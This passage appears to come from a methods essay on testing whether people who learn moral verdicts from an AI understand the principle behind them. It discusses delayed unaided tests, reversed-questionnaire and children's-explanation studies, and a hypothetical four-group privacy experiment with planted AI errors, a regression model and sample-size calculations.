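Rottman and colleagues compared these figures with those from a separate group of 32 children who had heard only facts about beavers. In that group 22% switched, and the difference from 59% is too large to be chance. But these children made both choices in one session. A child with no firm opinion might repeat her first answer half an hour later because she remembers it, but after three weeks she might have forgotten it and choose differently. Some switching after three weeks would therefore have happened anyway, and nobody measured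 how much. This gap in the evidence matters most for the children who heard the picture book in favour of rewarding work, since only 45% of them had switched by the last test.

The nine children who didn't return are less of a worry. Even if none of them had switched, the share who did would be 40 out of 77, or 52%.

A test with new materials is also less demanding than it sounds. The art teacher in the story divided prizes between two children who had finished 75% and 25% of their colouring, the same proportions as in every test. An earlier experiment in the same paper used stories about beavers sharing wood. Most children agreed afterwards that beavers should share it the way the story recommended, but few seem to have applied the lesson beyond beavers. Only 23% changed how they divided prizes between children, almost the same percentage as after hearing facts about beavers.

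A better test would include the reason one child had done less, which the original tests left out. The stories already supply two such reasons. In the version that favoured equal shares, one child finished less because her pencils were old and broken, while in the version that favoured rewarding work, one child had been fooling around. A child who understood that equal shares are fair because some people have a harder time than others might give equal prizes when the slower child had broken pencils but hesitate when he had been playing. A child who had only learned "the same for everyone" would treat both cases alike. Testing this weeks later would show how much of the reason children had kept, as well as the verdict.

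### Judging new claims without the AI

The case for testing people later, without the AI and on new material, also applies to factual judgment. Trattner (2026) develops it in *Verification Learning Theory* for people who use an AI to check whether evidence supports a claim. Suppose a company says that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, but the only trial was in trained athletes. Someone asked about the drink again later could answer by remembering the AI's verdict or by asking whether the people in the trial are like the people in the claim. Only the second method also works for claims about a reading app or a medicine, so a test needs new claims to show which one the person learned.

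Trattner expects performance during practice to be a poor guide to how much people learn, and sometimes a misleading one. If the AI is always right, the person who copies it does best during practice and learns least. In his simulations of learners with a perfectly accurate AI, those who did better during practice tended to do worse 90 days later. The simulations show only what follows from his assumptions, and he has no data from real learners. But the problem he describes would arise wherever people can copy the right answer.

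His proposed test also includes claims that call for a rule nobody practised, to catch people who have only become more cautious. Caution would change a learner's answers to every kind of claim, whereas learning the rule about who took part in the trial should improve only her answers to claims that depend on it. A moral experiment can do the same by adding cases about broken promises to a delayed test on privacy. An AI that taught people about consent to the use of information shouldn't much change how they judge a friend who cancels dinner.

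Trattner cites a month-long study of misinformation by Rani and colleagues, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025). Talking to an AI made participants about 21 percentage points more accurate while they had its help. But by the fourth week, their accuracy in judging new items alone right after using the AI had fallen by 15.3 points, mostly because they got worse at recognising fake content.

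The timing of the test makes a large difference. The study found a loss when it tested people just after they had used the AI, but their unaided judgments before using it in a session didn't change significantly over the month. Neither test showed a lasting gain. People may have relaxed after the AI had done the checking for them, and recovered by the next session. As Trattner notes, the study had no comparison group, so tiredness or harder items could also explain the decline.

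These participants gained no lasting ability to judge new items, whereas Costello and colleagues' participants kept their new opinion of a particular theory for two months. In ethics, too, a person might still think that the clinic was wrong to sell its records but not know how to judge a similar case involving a gym.

### Designing a delayed test for the privacy experiment

An experimenter should assign people at random to take the test either immediately or two weeks later, as Fong and Nisbett did. Giving everyone both tests is cheaper, but the first test gives people practice for the second, and they may repeat the answers they remember giving. If the budget allows only one group, the two tests should at least use different cases.

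The delayed test needs new cases of all four kinds, including some in a setting that never appeared in training, such as a school or a gym. A few of the original training cases should follow, and the two memory tests come last. If a learner repeats the AI's verdicts on the original cases but does no better than an untrained person on the new ones, she has retained little from training beyond the answers.

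The untrained group must wait the same two weeks before retesting. If a newspaper reports a huge theft of medical records in the meantime, everyone may judge hospitals more strictly when they return. Rottman and colleagues' comparison group couldn't have revealed such a change because it finished in one session.

Researchers also have to make sure that participants don't use AI during the follow-up. Teng and colleagues sent theirs by email, as most researchers would, and a participant at home can easily consult a chatbot. Costello and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their second experiment to discourage this, but participants could still use a phone. Holding the second session in a laboratory is safer, but more participants will probably drop out.

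Those missing participants can change the result. Suppose that 100 people read the AI's explanations and 100 see only its verdicts. Two weeks later, 80 of the first group return and get 80% of conflict cases right, and 90 of the second group return and get 60% right. The explanations seem to raise accuracy by 20 percentage points. If everyone who stayed away would have scored 50%, like an untrained person, the averages become 74% and 59%, and the benefit shrinks to 15 points. If the missing people from the first group would have got everything wrong and those from the second group everything right, both averages are 64% and the benefit disappears, though that assumption is absurdly pessimistic. The experimenter should report how many people left each group and repeat the analysis under different assumptions about how they would have scored.

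Comparing the people who dropped out with those who stayed is less informative. Teng and colleagues found that their six dropouts' first ratings were similar to everyone else's, but six people are too few to reveal any but a very large difference, and the first ratings couldn't show whether the chatbot had persuaded them. Reducing dropout is better. The follow-up took about three minutes, and the experimenters telephoned anyone who hadn't responded by the second day, which helped bring back 89% of the participants.

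## Asking people for their own reasons: reversed questionnaires and children's explanations

If a learner ticks "wrong" for the clinic's sale, we can't tell from the tick alone whether she condemned it because of the missing consent or because of the setting. The obvious way to find out is to ask her. Hills also counts explaining a verdict in one's own words among the abilities that make up moral understanding.

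Unfortunately, people can give fluent reasons for a verdict that they reached in some other way, or that they never reached at all.

### Defending the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated statements about general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can still be permissible. The others rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

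The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and a lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, revealing statements with the opposite meaning. The experimenters then asked participants to turn back to the first page, read out three of their answers and explain them. Two of the three answers were now next to reversed statements. For example, a participant who had given a 9 to forbidding surveillance now had a 9 next to a statement that governments should be permitted to carry it out.

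Participants noticed slightly under half of the reversals, usually concluding that they must have misread the question. This figure includes reversals where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. People noticed more often when their ratings were extreme, but even when they had given a rating of 1 or 9, they missed almost a third of the reversals. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely to notice than the rest.

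Many participants also argued for the reversed view. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations and estimated where on the scale each speaker stood, without knowing the original answers. They judged that 53% of participants argued unequivocally against their own original position at least once. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the reversed answers and 0.59 with the unaltered ones. So participants' explanations matched the reversed answers at least as well as they matched the unaltered ones.

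Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) say in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have replicated this kind of blindness in a variety of domains. The effect makes it harder to identify imitators by their explanations. The participants in the park quickly gave reasons for whatever was on the page, even though they had no argument to repeat and the experimenters stayed neutral. A learner who has picked up an AI's verdicts should find this even easier, because the AI has already given her a reason.

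The experiment doesn't show that people's reasons never influence their judgments. Someone who can argue for and against surveillance may understand the question well, since there are real considerations on both sides. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to say that people who miss a reversal had no real attitude, because that would imply that half of Swedes have no articulated views on their country's most visible moral controversies. An experimenter should be equally reluctant to conclude that a learner who defends a reversed answer about the clinic has understood nothing.

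### Children who condemned harmless acts

In the park study, people gave reasons for verdicts that weren't theirs. Children who have really adopted a new verdict can also be wrong about where it came from.

In *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions*, Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017) showed 120 seven-year-olds pictures of aliens doing 12 strange but apparently harmless things, such as covering their heads with sticks or sprinkling blue water into a puddle. The children said whether each act was "wrong" or "OK". One group heard an adult call every act disgusting, and another heard that every act was angering. A third group heard neither, but sat in a room the researchers had sprayed with an artificial fart smell. A control group only saw the pictures.

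Hearing that the acts were disgusting or angering roughly tripled the odds that a child would call them wrong, while the smell had no significant effect. Later in the session, the children looked at the pictures again and explained their verdicts. Only 6% of the explanations for "wrong" verdicts in the group that had heard about disgust mentioned it, and 9% in the group that had heard about anger mentioned anger or irritation. About two-thirds of all the explanations cited harm or unfairness, and the mix of reasons was similar in all four groups, including the one that had heard nothing.

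Rottman and colleagues suspect that the children didn't know what had changed their minds and made up plausible reasons afterwards. They also consider whether the word "disgusting" made children imagine a victim, but think the data count against this because children who heard the word didn't cite harm more often than the control group. However, the comparison covers only the acts that children called wrong. Suppose a child in the control group condemns three acts and cites harm for two, while a child who has heard about disgust imagines more victims, condemns six acts and cites harm for four. Both cite harm for two-thirds of the acts they condemn, even though the adult's words made the second child see harm in more acts. To detect this effect, the researchers would need to ask about harm for every act, including those the children accepted.

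In a second study, 30 other children heard reasons like the ones children had given in the first. The adult said that an act hurt others, was unfair, hurt the aliens themselves or was weird. Half the reasons suited the act poorly. For example, the adult said that covering one's head with sticks was unfair because it stopped others from getting what they needed. The children condemned seven of the 12 acts on average, and whether the reason suited the act made no detectable difference. Adults may be harder to persuade with poor reasons, since absurd reasons put people off in the experiment by Landes and colleagues.

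This time the children's explanations tended to match what they had heard, except when the adult had called the act weird. About three months later, the 28 children who returned condemned fewer acts than before, though still more than the control group from the first study. Their explanations no longer matched what they had heard and had gone back to the usual mixture.

An experimenter who collected reasons only on the first day would have concluded that these children had learned why the acts were wrong. Asking for reasons again at the delayed test is therefore worthwhile in the privacy experiment. A learner who still objects to the clinic's sale but now says that medical records are special has kept the AI's verdict but lost the principle behind it.

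### Choosing reasons from a list

Recognising a good reason is easier than producing one, so a test could let people choose from a list. The Defining Issues Test, which began in the 1970s as an alternative to Kohlberg's interviews, works this way. People read six dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug for his wife, then rate and rank short considerations by importance. They score higher if they favour considerations based on shared ideals over those based on personal interests or keeping the existing rules.

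*A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) defends the test by pointing out that people know what they have concluded much better than how they got there. It adds that people in interviews tend to say whatever the interviewer's theory predicts. Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, whose work he admired, and those of his critic Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists. A list would also be fairer to someone like Sliwa's Julie, who can't put her reasons into words.

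A learner might choose reasons to please the AI or the experimenter, so it matters whether people can fake a high score. *The influence of political ideology on DIT scores* (Bernardi, Bean and Massey, 2004) describes a 1975 experiment in which McGeorge asked people to fake good or bad answers. Participants could lower their scores but not raise them. Hau got the same result in *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, when Chinese junior high school students tried to answer like someone with high principles of justice. These results suggest that people can't pick out reasons more advanced than their own thinking.

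Later experiments by Fisher and Sweeney complicate this. Accounting students raised their scores when asked to answer as an "extremely liberal" person would. In another experiment, Fisher and Sweeney asked some students to identify the statements designed to represent the highest level of moral judgment. Conservatives given this instruction scored higher than conservatives who took the test normally, and the usual gap between liberals and conservatives vanished. Apparently, some conservatives could already recognise the "higher" reasons but didn't agree with them. Bernardi and colleagues dispute the findings, mainly because of how Fisher and Sweeney sorted students by politics. In *What does the DIT measure?* (1999), Thoma, Barnett and colleagues respond to similar research. They accept that instructions can change scores but deny that this is direct evidence about the test's validity.

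Even if McGeorge was right, his result does little to rule out imitation in an experiment with an AI. His participants had to work out which reasons would score well, whereas someone who has just read twenty explanations about consent knows which reason to choose. A correct choice from a list is therefore weak evidence of understanding. A wrong choice is more informative, because a learner who still picks "the records were medical" probably hasn't learned the principle at all.

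### Collecting and scoring written reasons

Experimenters can learn more from written reasons if they also collect some before training. Each participant could explain two privacy verdicts before training and two afterwards, with the order of the two pairs of stories randomized. If a participant writes "nobody asked them" before encountering the AI, the experimenter can't attribute her use of that reason afterwards to the AI.

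The people who score the answers shouldn't know who wrote them or when. Hall and colleagues removed from their transcripts everything the experimenters had said and any words that revealed which side the participant had taken. In the privacy experiment, the researcher could mix the answers from before and after training and hide the group and the verdict. Two coders would then independently mark which fact each reason depends on. Rottman and colleagues had two coders classify every explanation and reported an agreement of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

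Coders may still be able to tell from vocabulary which writers read the AI's explanations. Asking them to guess each writer's group would show how well they can do this. If they guess much better than chance, they may also have scored unclear answers from this group more generously.

The vocabulary is worth measuring separately. Suppose the AI wrote, "The clinic used the records for a purpose the patients had not agreed to." Two learners then explain why a gym was wrong to use its membership list for advertising:

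- "It used the list for a purpose the members had not agreed to."
- "People gave the gym their birthdays to prove their age, and it sent them adverts."

Four of the eleven three-word sequences in the top answer also appear in the AI's sentence, compared with none in the bottom answer. The bottom answer never mentions agreement, but it identifies what the members had given their information for, which is harder to do by copying.

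A learner whose words overlap with the AI's explanations may not have copied them, since "had not agreed to" is a natural way to make the point. The verdict-only control group provides a baseline, because its members share words with the explanations only by coincidence. A learner can also paraphrase a sentence she hasn't thought about, so a lack of overlap doesn't prove understanding. The measure is most useful for deciding which learners need harder questions.

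### Which fact would change the verdict?

A better check on a stated reason is whether the person's other judgments follow it. *Reasons or Rationalisations* reports a test of this kind in research on moral dumbfounding, in which people insist that an act is wrong without being able to defend a reason. Few participants mentioned harm as a reason, endorsed it and applied it consistently in different contexts. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) are more sceptical about dumbfounding. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, they re-examine a well-known, supposedly harmless case in which a brother and sister have protected sex on holiday. Rottman and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people don't accept that such an act is harmless. If so, harm may really be their reason, and the only way to find out is to see what they say when the harm changes.

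In the privacy experiment, the researcher can ask, "What one change to this story would reverse your verdict?" A learner who condemned the clinic's sale of records might answer that the patients had agreed, that an office had sold the records instead, or that the clinic hadn't made any money. The researcher then makes that change and asks for a new verdict. If the learner named the patients' agreement but still condemns a sale they agreed to, her original verdict probably didn't depend on consent.

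Most people will remember what they have just written and try to be consistent, so the changed story should come later, ideally at the delayed test, mixed with stories in which other facts have changed. The researcher can prepare a changed story for each of the most common answers in advance, so that everyone can judge all of them. This also shows which learners reverse their verdicts when a fact they never mentioned changes.

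A learner who merely obeys the AI's principle will still pass this test, because the principle specifies which fact to name. To detect her, the researcher needs a case in which following the principle's wording seems to be a mistake.

### An unconscious patient

Suppose an unconscious woman arrives at a hospital, and a doctor opens her records from another clinic to find out which drugs could kill her. She hasn't agreed to this use, so the AI's principle, taken literally, forbids it.

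Most people will say the doctor acted rightly, but some may have thought only about saving the patient's life. Two more versions of the story help distinguish them from people who also considered consent.

| Version | Follows the principle's wording | Allows anything that might save a life | Sees why consent matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is unconscious, and the doctor reads her records to find out which drugs are dangerous | wrong | acceptable | acceptable |
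| She is awake and could easily be asked, but the doctor reads them for the same purpose without asking | wrong | acceptable | wrong |
| She is unconscious, and the doctor reads them to see whether she would suit a future drug trial | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Someone who sees why consent matters can explain this pattern. Asking people lets them decide what happens to their own information. The unconscious woman can't decide, and she would almost certainly want the doctor to look, so opening her records serves the same purpose as asking. Once she is awake, the doctor has no excuse for deciding for her. The last version identifies people who think consent stops mattering as soon as a patient can't give it, since they would also accept the search for trial patients.

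The researcher can also ask the learner which fact would reverse her verdict on the original emergency. Answers like "if the patient had woken up" or "if she had told the clinic never to share them" suggest that the learner knows what the exception depends on, while "if it weren't a hospital" suggests that she doesn't. If the researcher adds a written refusal to the story, thoughtful people may disagree about what the doctor should do, so coders should look at whether the learner takes the refusal seriously, whichever verdict she reaches.

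These cases must stay out of the main score because, if the stated principle is the answer key, a learner who follows its wording gets all three versions right, while the one who understands it best loses a point. The AI must also never have discussed emergencies in training, or the learner could be repeating the AI's exception.

### Asking for an exception

The experimenter can also ask learners to invent a case where the principle should give way. The instructions could rule out medical emergencies, which are familiar from hospital dramas. A learner might describe an office manager who searches a missing colleague's calendar because his family can't find him. The learner could then change one detail so that the principle applies again, such as having the colleague tell his family he wants to be left alone for a week.

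A weaker answer would be that a manager may search the calendar "if the employee signs a form". The employee has then agreed, so this isn't an exception to the principle. Someone who knows only the rule's wording could easily make this mistake. An answer such as "in an emergency" is better but too vague to score without a follow-up question about what the emergency changes.

Some learners will say that there are no exceptions, which could be mere obedience or a considered view. A learner might write, for example, that if organisations may guess what people would have agreed to, they will guess whatever suits them. Coders should give her credit for this, because it is a reason for keeping the rule strict that isn't in the rule itself. Asking her what would be lost by refusing to help the unconscious woman would show whether she sees the drawback of her position.

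### When the question teaches the answer

All these questions have a side effect. Someone who has to explain her verdicts may start to understand them for the first time.

There is good evidence for this outside ethics. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi et al., 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain things to themselves moderately improved learning. Learners' own explanations sometimes worked better than the ones teachers gave them.

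In their own research, people played the board games Connect Four and Othello with an AI coach. In the Othello study, 111 people solved one puzzle with the AI's help and two similar puzzles alone. Those who more often told the AI their own thinking later did better without it (a correlation of 0.36), while those who more often asked it for the solution did worse (−0.22). While people had the AI's help, asking for solutions was associated with better results.

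Nobody assigned these players to think aloud, so the habit may be more common among people who engage more with puzzles. The players' measured skill before they used the AI didn't explain the correlation, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a disposition might. People who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages also did better alone than a group of 100 who had never had the AI. That result has the same weakness, because it compares the players who thought aloud most with everyone in the other group, not just those who would have done so as often.

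Asking learners to explain could also strengthen imitation. Hall and colleagues suggest that people who unknowingly argue for a reversed view may persuade themselves more effectively than anyone else could. If a researcher asks why the AI was right to excuse a manager, a learner may invent a justification for the planted error and come to believe it. Researchers should therefore always ask about the learner's own verdict.

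The best way to measure these effects is to ask only half the participants for reasons, chosen at random within each group. The others could summarise the stories instead, so that everyone spends about as long reading and writing. These invented figures show accuracy on conflict cases at a later test:

| Training | Asked for reasons | Wrote summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts with explanations | 82% | 78% |
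| Verdicts only | 68% | 50% |

The AI's explanations raised accuracy by 28 points among people who wrote summaries but by only 14 among those who gave reasons, so an experiment that asked everyone for reasons would have found half the benefit. The difference was smaller among those who gave reasons because having to explain the verdicts helped many people in the verdict-only group work out the principle themselves.

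The main comparison should use the people who wrote summaries, since ordinary users of an AI rarely have to justify their verdicts to a researcher. Using only half the sample makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large, so the experiment needs more participants. After the last verdict, the experimenter can ask everyone for reasons, because the question can no longer change the scores.

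## A combined experiment worked through with numbers

None of the experiments described so far excludes all five rival explanations of a good score. The table shows, for each experiment and each explanation, whether a learner whose score had that explanation would have answered differently from someone who understood. For example, *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) checked unaided diagnoses against surgical findings or three years of follow-up, so nobody could do well by guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

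| Experiment | Surface memory | Predicting the adviser | Obeying the principle | Agreement effect | Demand effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utech's stories about breakages | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Krügel and colleagues' footbridge advice | no | no | no | no | no |
| Landes and colleagues' everyday dilemmas | no | no | no | no | no |
| *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* | no | no | no | no | no |
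| Drawings of Builders and Diggers | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Tissue samples with a planted error | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| He and colleagues' lung scans | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Fong and Nisbett's statistics training | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Teng and colleagues' chatbot conversations | no | no | no | no | no |
| Costello and colleagues' conspiracy dialogues | no | no | no | partly | no |

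An experiment with five noes in the table can still be informative. Krügel and colleagues used a verdict-only control to show that people follow advice even when it comes with no argument, so later experiments need such a group. But nothing in the table can identify a learner who follows a principle without understanding its point.

### Has anyone run the full test?

A limited search on 6 December 2026 found no published study that gives people an AI's moral explanations and then tests them, alone and after a delay, on new cases that show whether their answers follow the stated principle, surface similarity or the AI's own verdict.

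The closest study to this combined experiment is *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another that argued from overall consequences. Each of 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots, and judged the same dilemmas alone a week before and two weeks after. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act breaks a moral rule but does enough good to be justified by its consequences. In the other half, the act is wrong on both principles. This let the researchers calculate separate scores for how much each person relied on rules and on consequences.

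The rule-based chatbot raised the average rule score from −0.23 to 0.60, and the score was still 0.37 two weeks later. The other chatbot raised the average consequence score from −0.24 to 0.60, and that score was 0.44 two weeks later. Roughly three-quarters of each shift remained after two weeks.

Participants had already discussed every dilemma on the final test, so the lasting shift could come from remembering their answers or, as Lyu and colleagues think, from having internalised the arguments. The experiment also had no verdict-only control and no planted errors.

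Their second experiment did include new questions, though without a delay. After the dilemmas, 274 Americans said how likely they were to vote for 11 new policies. According to the researchers' analysis, the rule-based chatbot made people rely more on rules, which lowered their support for all 11. Support fell by an estimated 0.27 points on a seven-point scale for allowing torture of terrorists and 0.26 for restricting gun ownership. Someone who had grasped why harming people is wrong should presumably have turned against torture more than against gun restrictions. The uniform drop looks more like a general reluctance to approve anything new, which is close to what the researchers had predicted.

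Other studies are less similar to this experiment. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged a trolley dilemma, read an AI's counterargument and immediately judged the same dilemma again. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports large gains in people's awareness of ethical issues after group discussions with AI agents. But one participant said that just having the chance to discuss ethics had helped, and the study only compared the same people before and after, so it can't show how much the AI added.

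### Four groups and 36 training cases

The privacy example can be extended into an experiment that would fill this gap. Nobody has run it, so the results below are hypothetical.

The AI's stated principle is still that people may use information only for purposes its owner agreed to. Participants read 36 training stories, half set in hospitals and half in offices. The owner agreed to the use in half of the stories. In 24 stories an ordinary employee uses the information, and the AI judges these by consent. Six stories are about managers, whom the AI always excuses, and six are about temporary workers, whom it always condemns.

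This plants six errors. The AI excuses three managers who had no consent and condemns three temporary workers who had it. It follows its principle in the other 30 cases (83%). The errors have to go in both directions. If the AI never condemned anything the principle allows, the experimenter couldn't vary the AI's pattern independently of the principle.

The experimenter assigns participants at random to four groups:

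- People in the group with verdicts and explanations see the AI's principle, all 36 verdicts and explanations for 24 of them. The 12 unexplained verdicts include the six errors and six sound verdicts.
- The verdict-only control sees the 36 verdicts.
- The group with explanations but no verdicts sees the principle and the facts that matter in the same 24 cases, and has to work out the verdicts alone.
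- The practice group reads and judges the 36 stories without any AI.

One study gives some reason to expect the explanations to help. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that, in a decision task outside ethics, people learned more when they made a choice and then read an AI explanation that addressed their likely misconception than when they had no AI support. The practice group allows the same kind of comparison here, which is needed because people may learn something just by thinking about 36 cases.

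Two weeks later, everyone judges 16 new stories alone.

### Eight kinds of test case

Each test story closely copies one of the 24 training stories about ordinary employees, but a manager or a temporary worker now uses the information. Independent raters check the resemblance without seeing the job titles or the sentences about consent. Each test case then has three separate properties:

- P is the verdict that the principle supports.
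- S is the AI's verdict on the most similar training case.
- A is the verdict that the AI's pattern would give, including its planted errors.

Suppose training includes two stories. In one, a hospital porter copied a patient's address without asking, so that he could send her flowers, and the AI called this wrong. In the other, an office clerk put a colleague's birthday on a shared calendar with the colleague's agreement, and the AI called this acceptable. Eight test cases come from these two stories.

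| Test case | P | S | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager sends flowers, patient hadn't agreed | wrong | wrong | acceptable |
| Manager sends flowers, patient had agreed | acceptable | wrong | acceptable |
| Temporary worker sends flowers, patient hadn't agreed | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Temporary worker sends flowers, patient had agreed | acceptable | wrong | wrong |
| Manager shares birthday, colleague hadn't agreed | wrong | acceptable | acceptable |
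| Manager shares birthday, colleague had agreed | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Temporary worker shares birthday, colleague hadn't agreed | wrong | acceptable | wrong |
| Temporary worker shares birthday, colleague had agreed | acceptable | acceptable | wrong |

Each participant judges 16 cases, two of each kind, each based on a different training story. Half are conflict cases, in which P and S disagree. For half the participants, the porter had permission in training and the clerk didn't. This reverses S for both stories, so a difficult story affects conflict cases and match cases equally.

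### The regression model

A logistic regression estimates how strongly each property influences people's verdicts:

logit Pr(wrong) = b0 + bP P + bS S + bA A

Pr(wrong) is the probability that a participant calls the act wrong, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, a logit of 1 means 73%, and a logit of 2 means 88%. P, S and A each equal 1 when they point to "wrong" and −1 when they point to "acceptable".

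The term b0 measures general strictness, because it raises or lowers the chance of "wrong" in every case. The coefficient bP measures how far people's verdicts follow the principle, bS how far they follow the most similar training case, and bA how far they follow the AI's pattern. If one of these three coefficients is 1.5 and the other terms are zero, people's verdicts will match that property 82% of the time.

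| Learner | bP | bS | bA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands why consent matters | large | near zero | near zero |
| Remembers the training stories | near zero | large | near zero |
| Models the AI's verdicts | near zero | near zero | large |
| Obeys the principle | large | near zero | near zero |

Someone who tries to predict the AI but misses its exceptions will also have a large bP, so the experimenter still needs to ask everyone at the end what the AI would have said about a few managers and temporary workers.

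Here is one set of results the experiment might produce, with b0 at zero in every group. The last column follows from the coefficients.

| Group | bP | bS | bA | Accuracy on conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts with explanations | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 76% |
| Verdicts only | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 61% |
| Explanations without verdicts | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 79% |
| Practice without the AI | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 69% |

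In the case of the manager who shares a colleague's birthday without asking, P is 1, while S and A are both −1. For people who saw verdicts with explanations, the logit is 1.4 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so 67% call this wrong. For the verdict-only control, the logit is 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.3, so 43% do.

In this imaginary case, people would have learned most from the AI if they had not seen its verdicts. Adding explanations to the verdicts raised accuracy on conflict cases by 15 points, but about half of that gain only made up for the bare verdicts, which had left people 8 points worse than practice alone. People who read explanations also kept some of the AI's exceptions (a bA of 0.5), while those who never saw its verdicts hardly favoured managers.

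A group's coefficients are averages that can hide very different learners, so the model should let them vary from person to person.

### Agreement and demand need groups of their own

The model can only estimate a coefficient for something that varies between test cases independently of P, S and A, so simply adding one coefficient for the agreement effect and another for the demand effect would not work.

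During the unaided test, nobody sees the AI's verdicts, so the test can't measure the effect of seeing them. If the experimenter showed them, they would be identical to A, and the experimenter couldn't use the model to tell whether a participant had learned the AI's pattern or was just reading its answer. Showing random verdicts would break this link, but it would also make the AI look as if it had stopped working. It is better to train an extra group with verdicts and explanations and let it see the AI's verdicts during the test. The agreement effect is the difference between this group and the one that took the test unaided.

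Demand effects create a similar problem. If a participant guesses that the researchers want her to judge by consent, the answer she thinks they want matches P in every case, so trying to help them would make bP larger.

*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) offers a useful model for dealing with this. Participants made 13 choices between following a moral rule and doing what seemed to have the best consequences, and saw how each choice turned out. For some people the rule always worked out well, and for others the cost–benefit choice did. In the fourth experiment, researchers from a different institution then measured people's moral convictions and donations in what looked like an unrelated study, about two hours later on average. The effects of learning carried over to this study among people who seemed to have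 learned a general strategy.

Maier and colleagues conclude that this rules out demand, but it only makes demand much less likely. They planned to test for the carry-over only among people who had learned such a strategy, and they identified those people from their choices during training. Someone who always preferred cost–benefit reasoning could look like a good learner if it happened to lead to good outcomes and like a poor one if it didn't. The two sets of "good learners" might then differ even if the training had changed nobody. Their analysis allows for people who don't learn, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

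The privacy experiment can avoid it by comparing everyone in the groups they were assigned to. All four main groups and the group that tests for agreement would take the delayed test in a survey that seems to come from other researchers. For the agreement group, the survey would be presented as a trial of the same AI. A sixth group would train with verdicts and explanations but take the test openly as part of the AI study, after a hint that the researchers expect people to judge as the AI's explanations recommend. If this group does much better than the group that had the same training but took the disguised test, demand can raise scores here, and disguising the test was worthwhile.

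### How many people?

The main comparison is between verdicts with explanations and verdicts alone, on conflict cases. Suppose the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 60% accuracy, at the 5% significance level. If each person gives one answer, the number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.75, p₂ is 0.60 and p is their average, 0.675. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The top of the fraction is about (1.30 + 0.55)², or 3.42, and the bottom is 0.0225, so each group needs about 152 people.

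Collecting several answers from each person reduces this number, but not in proportion to the number of answers, because a person who copies the AI once will probably do it again. If each person gives m answers and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the number becomes 152 × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ÷ m.

| Conflict cases per person | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 152 | 152 |
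| 4 | 50 | 73 | 107 |
| 8 | 33 | 59 | 99 |
| 16 | 24 | 53 | 95 |

The last column is probably the most realistic, because the spread of error rates in Vicente and Matute's third tissue experiment of 2023 implies a correlation of about 0.6. The privacy experiment would then need 99 people per group with eight conflict cases per person, or 95 with sixteen.

### How many stories?

That calculation assumes explanations help equally with every story, but they may help a lot with the flowers story and not at all with the birthday story. An experimenter who wants to draw conclusions about privacy cases in general has to treat the stories as a sample, just like the people.

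The medical experiments show how much the choice of cases can affect accuracy. In He and colleagues' first experiment, novices who never had AI help diagnosed 67.8% of 30 scans correctly. In the second, a similar group diagnosed 77.8% of the last 15 scans correctly. Practice and differences between the groups may explain part of this 10-point gap, but it is about three times the 3.2 points that training with the AI added to unaided accuracy in the first experiment.

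Landes and colleagues treated both people and dilemmas as samples in their first experiment, which used six dilemmas. For the second, they kept only two, chosen from those where the AI's advice had clearly made a difference. This was sensible for studying whether the AI's earlier performance affected its influence, but it means the average shift they found describes dilemmas on which people were already known to be persuadable.

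Suppose the benefit of explanations averages 15 points but varies between stories with a standard deviation of 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the average benefit, the experimenter needs a standard error of about 5.4 points (15 ÷ 2.8). If everyone judges the same eight conflict stories, variation between stories contributes 10 ÷ √8, or 3.5 points, to the standard error. Variation between people must then contribute less, so the number of people needed rises from 99 to about 175 per group. If the standard deviation between stories were 16 points, the stories alone would contribute 5.7 points, and no number of people would give an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

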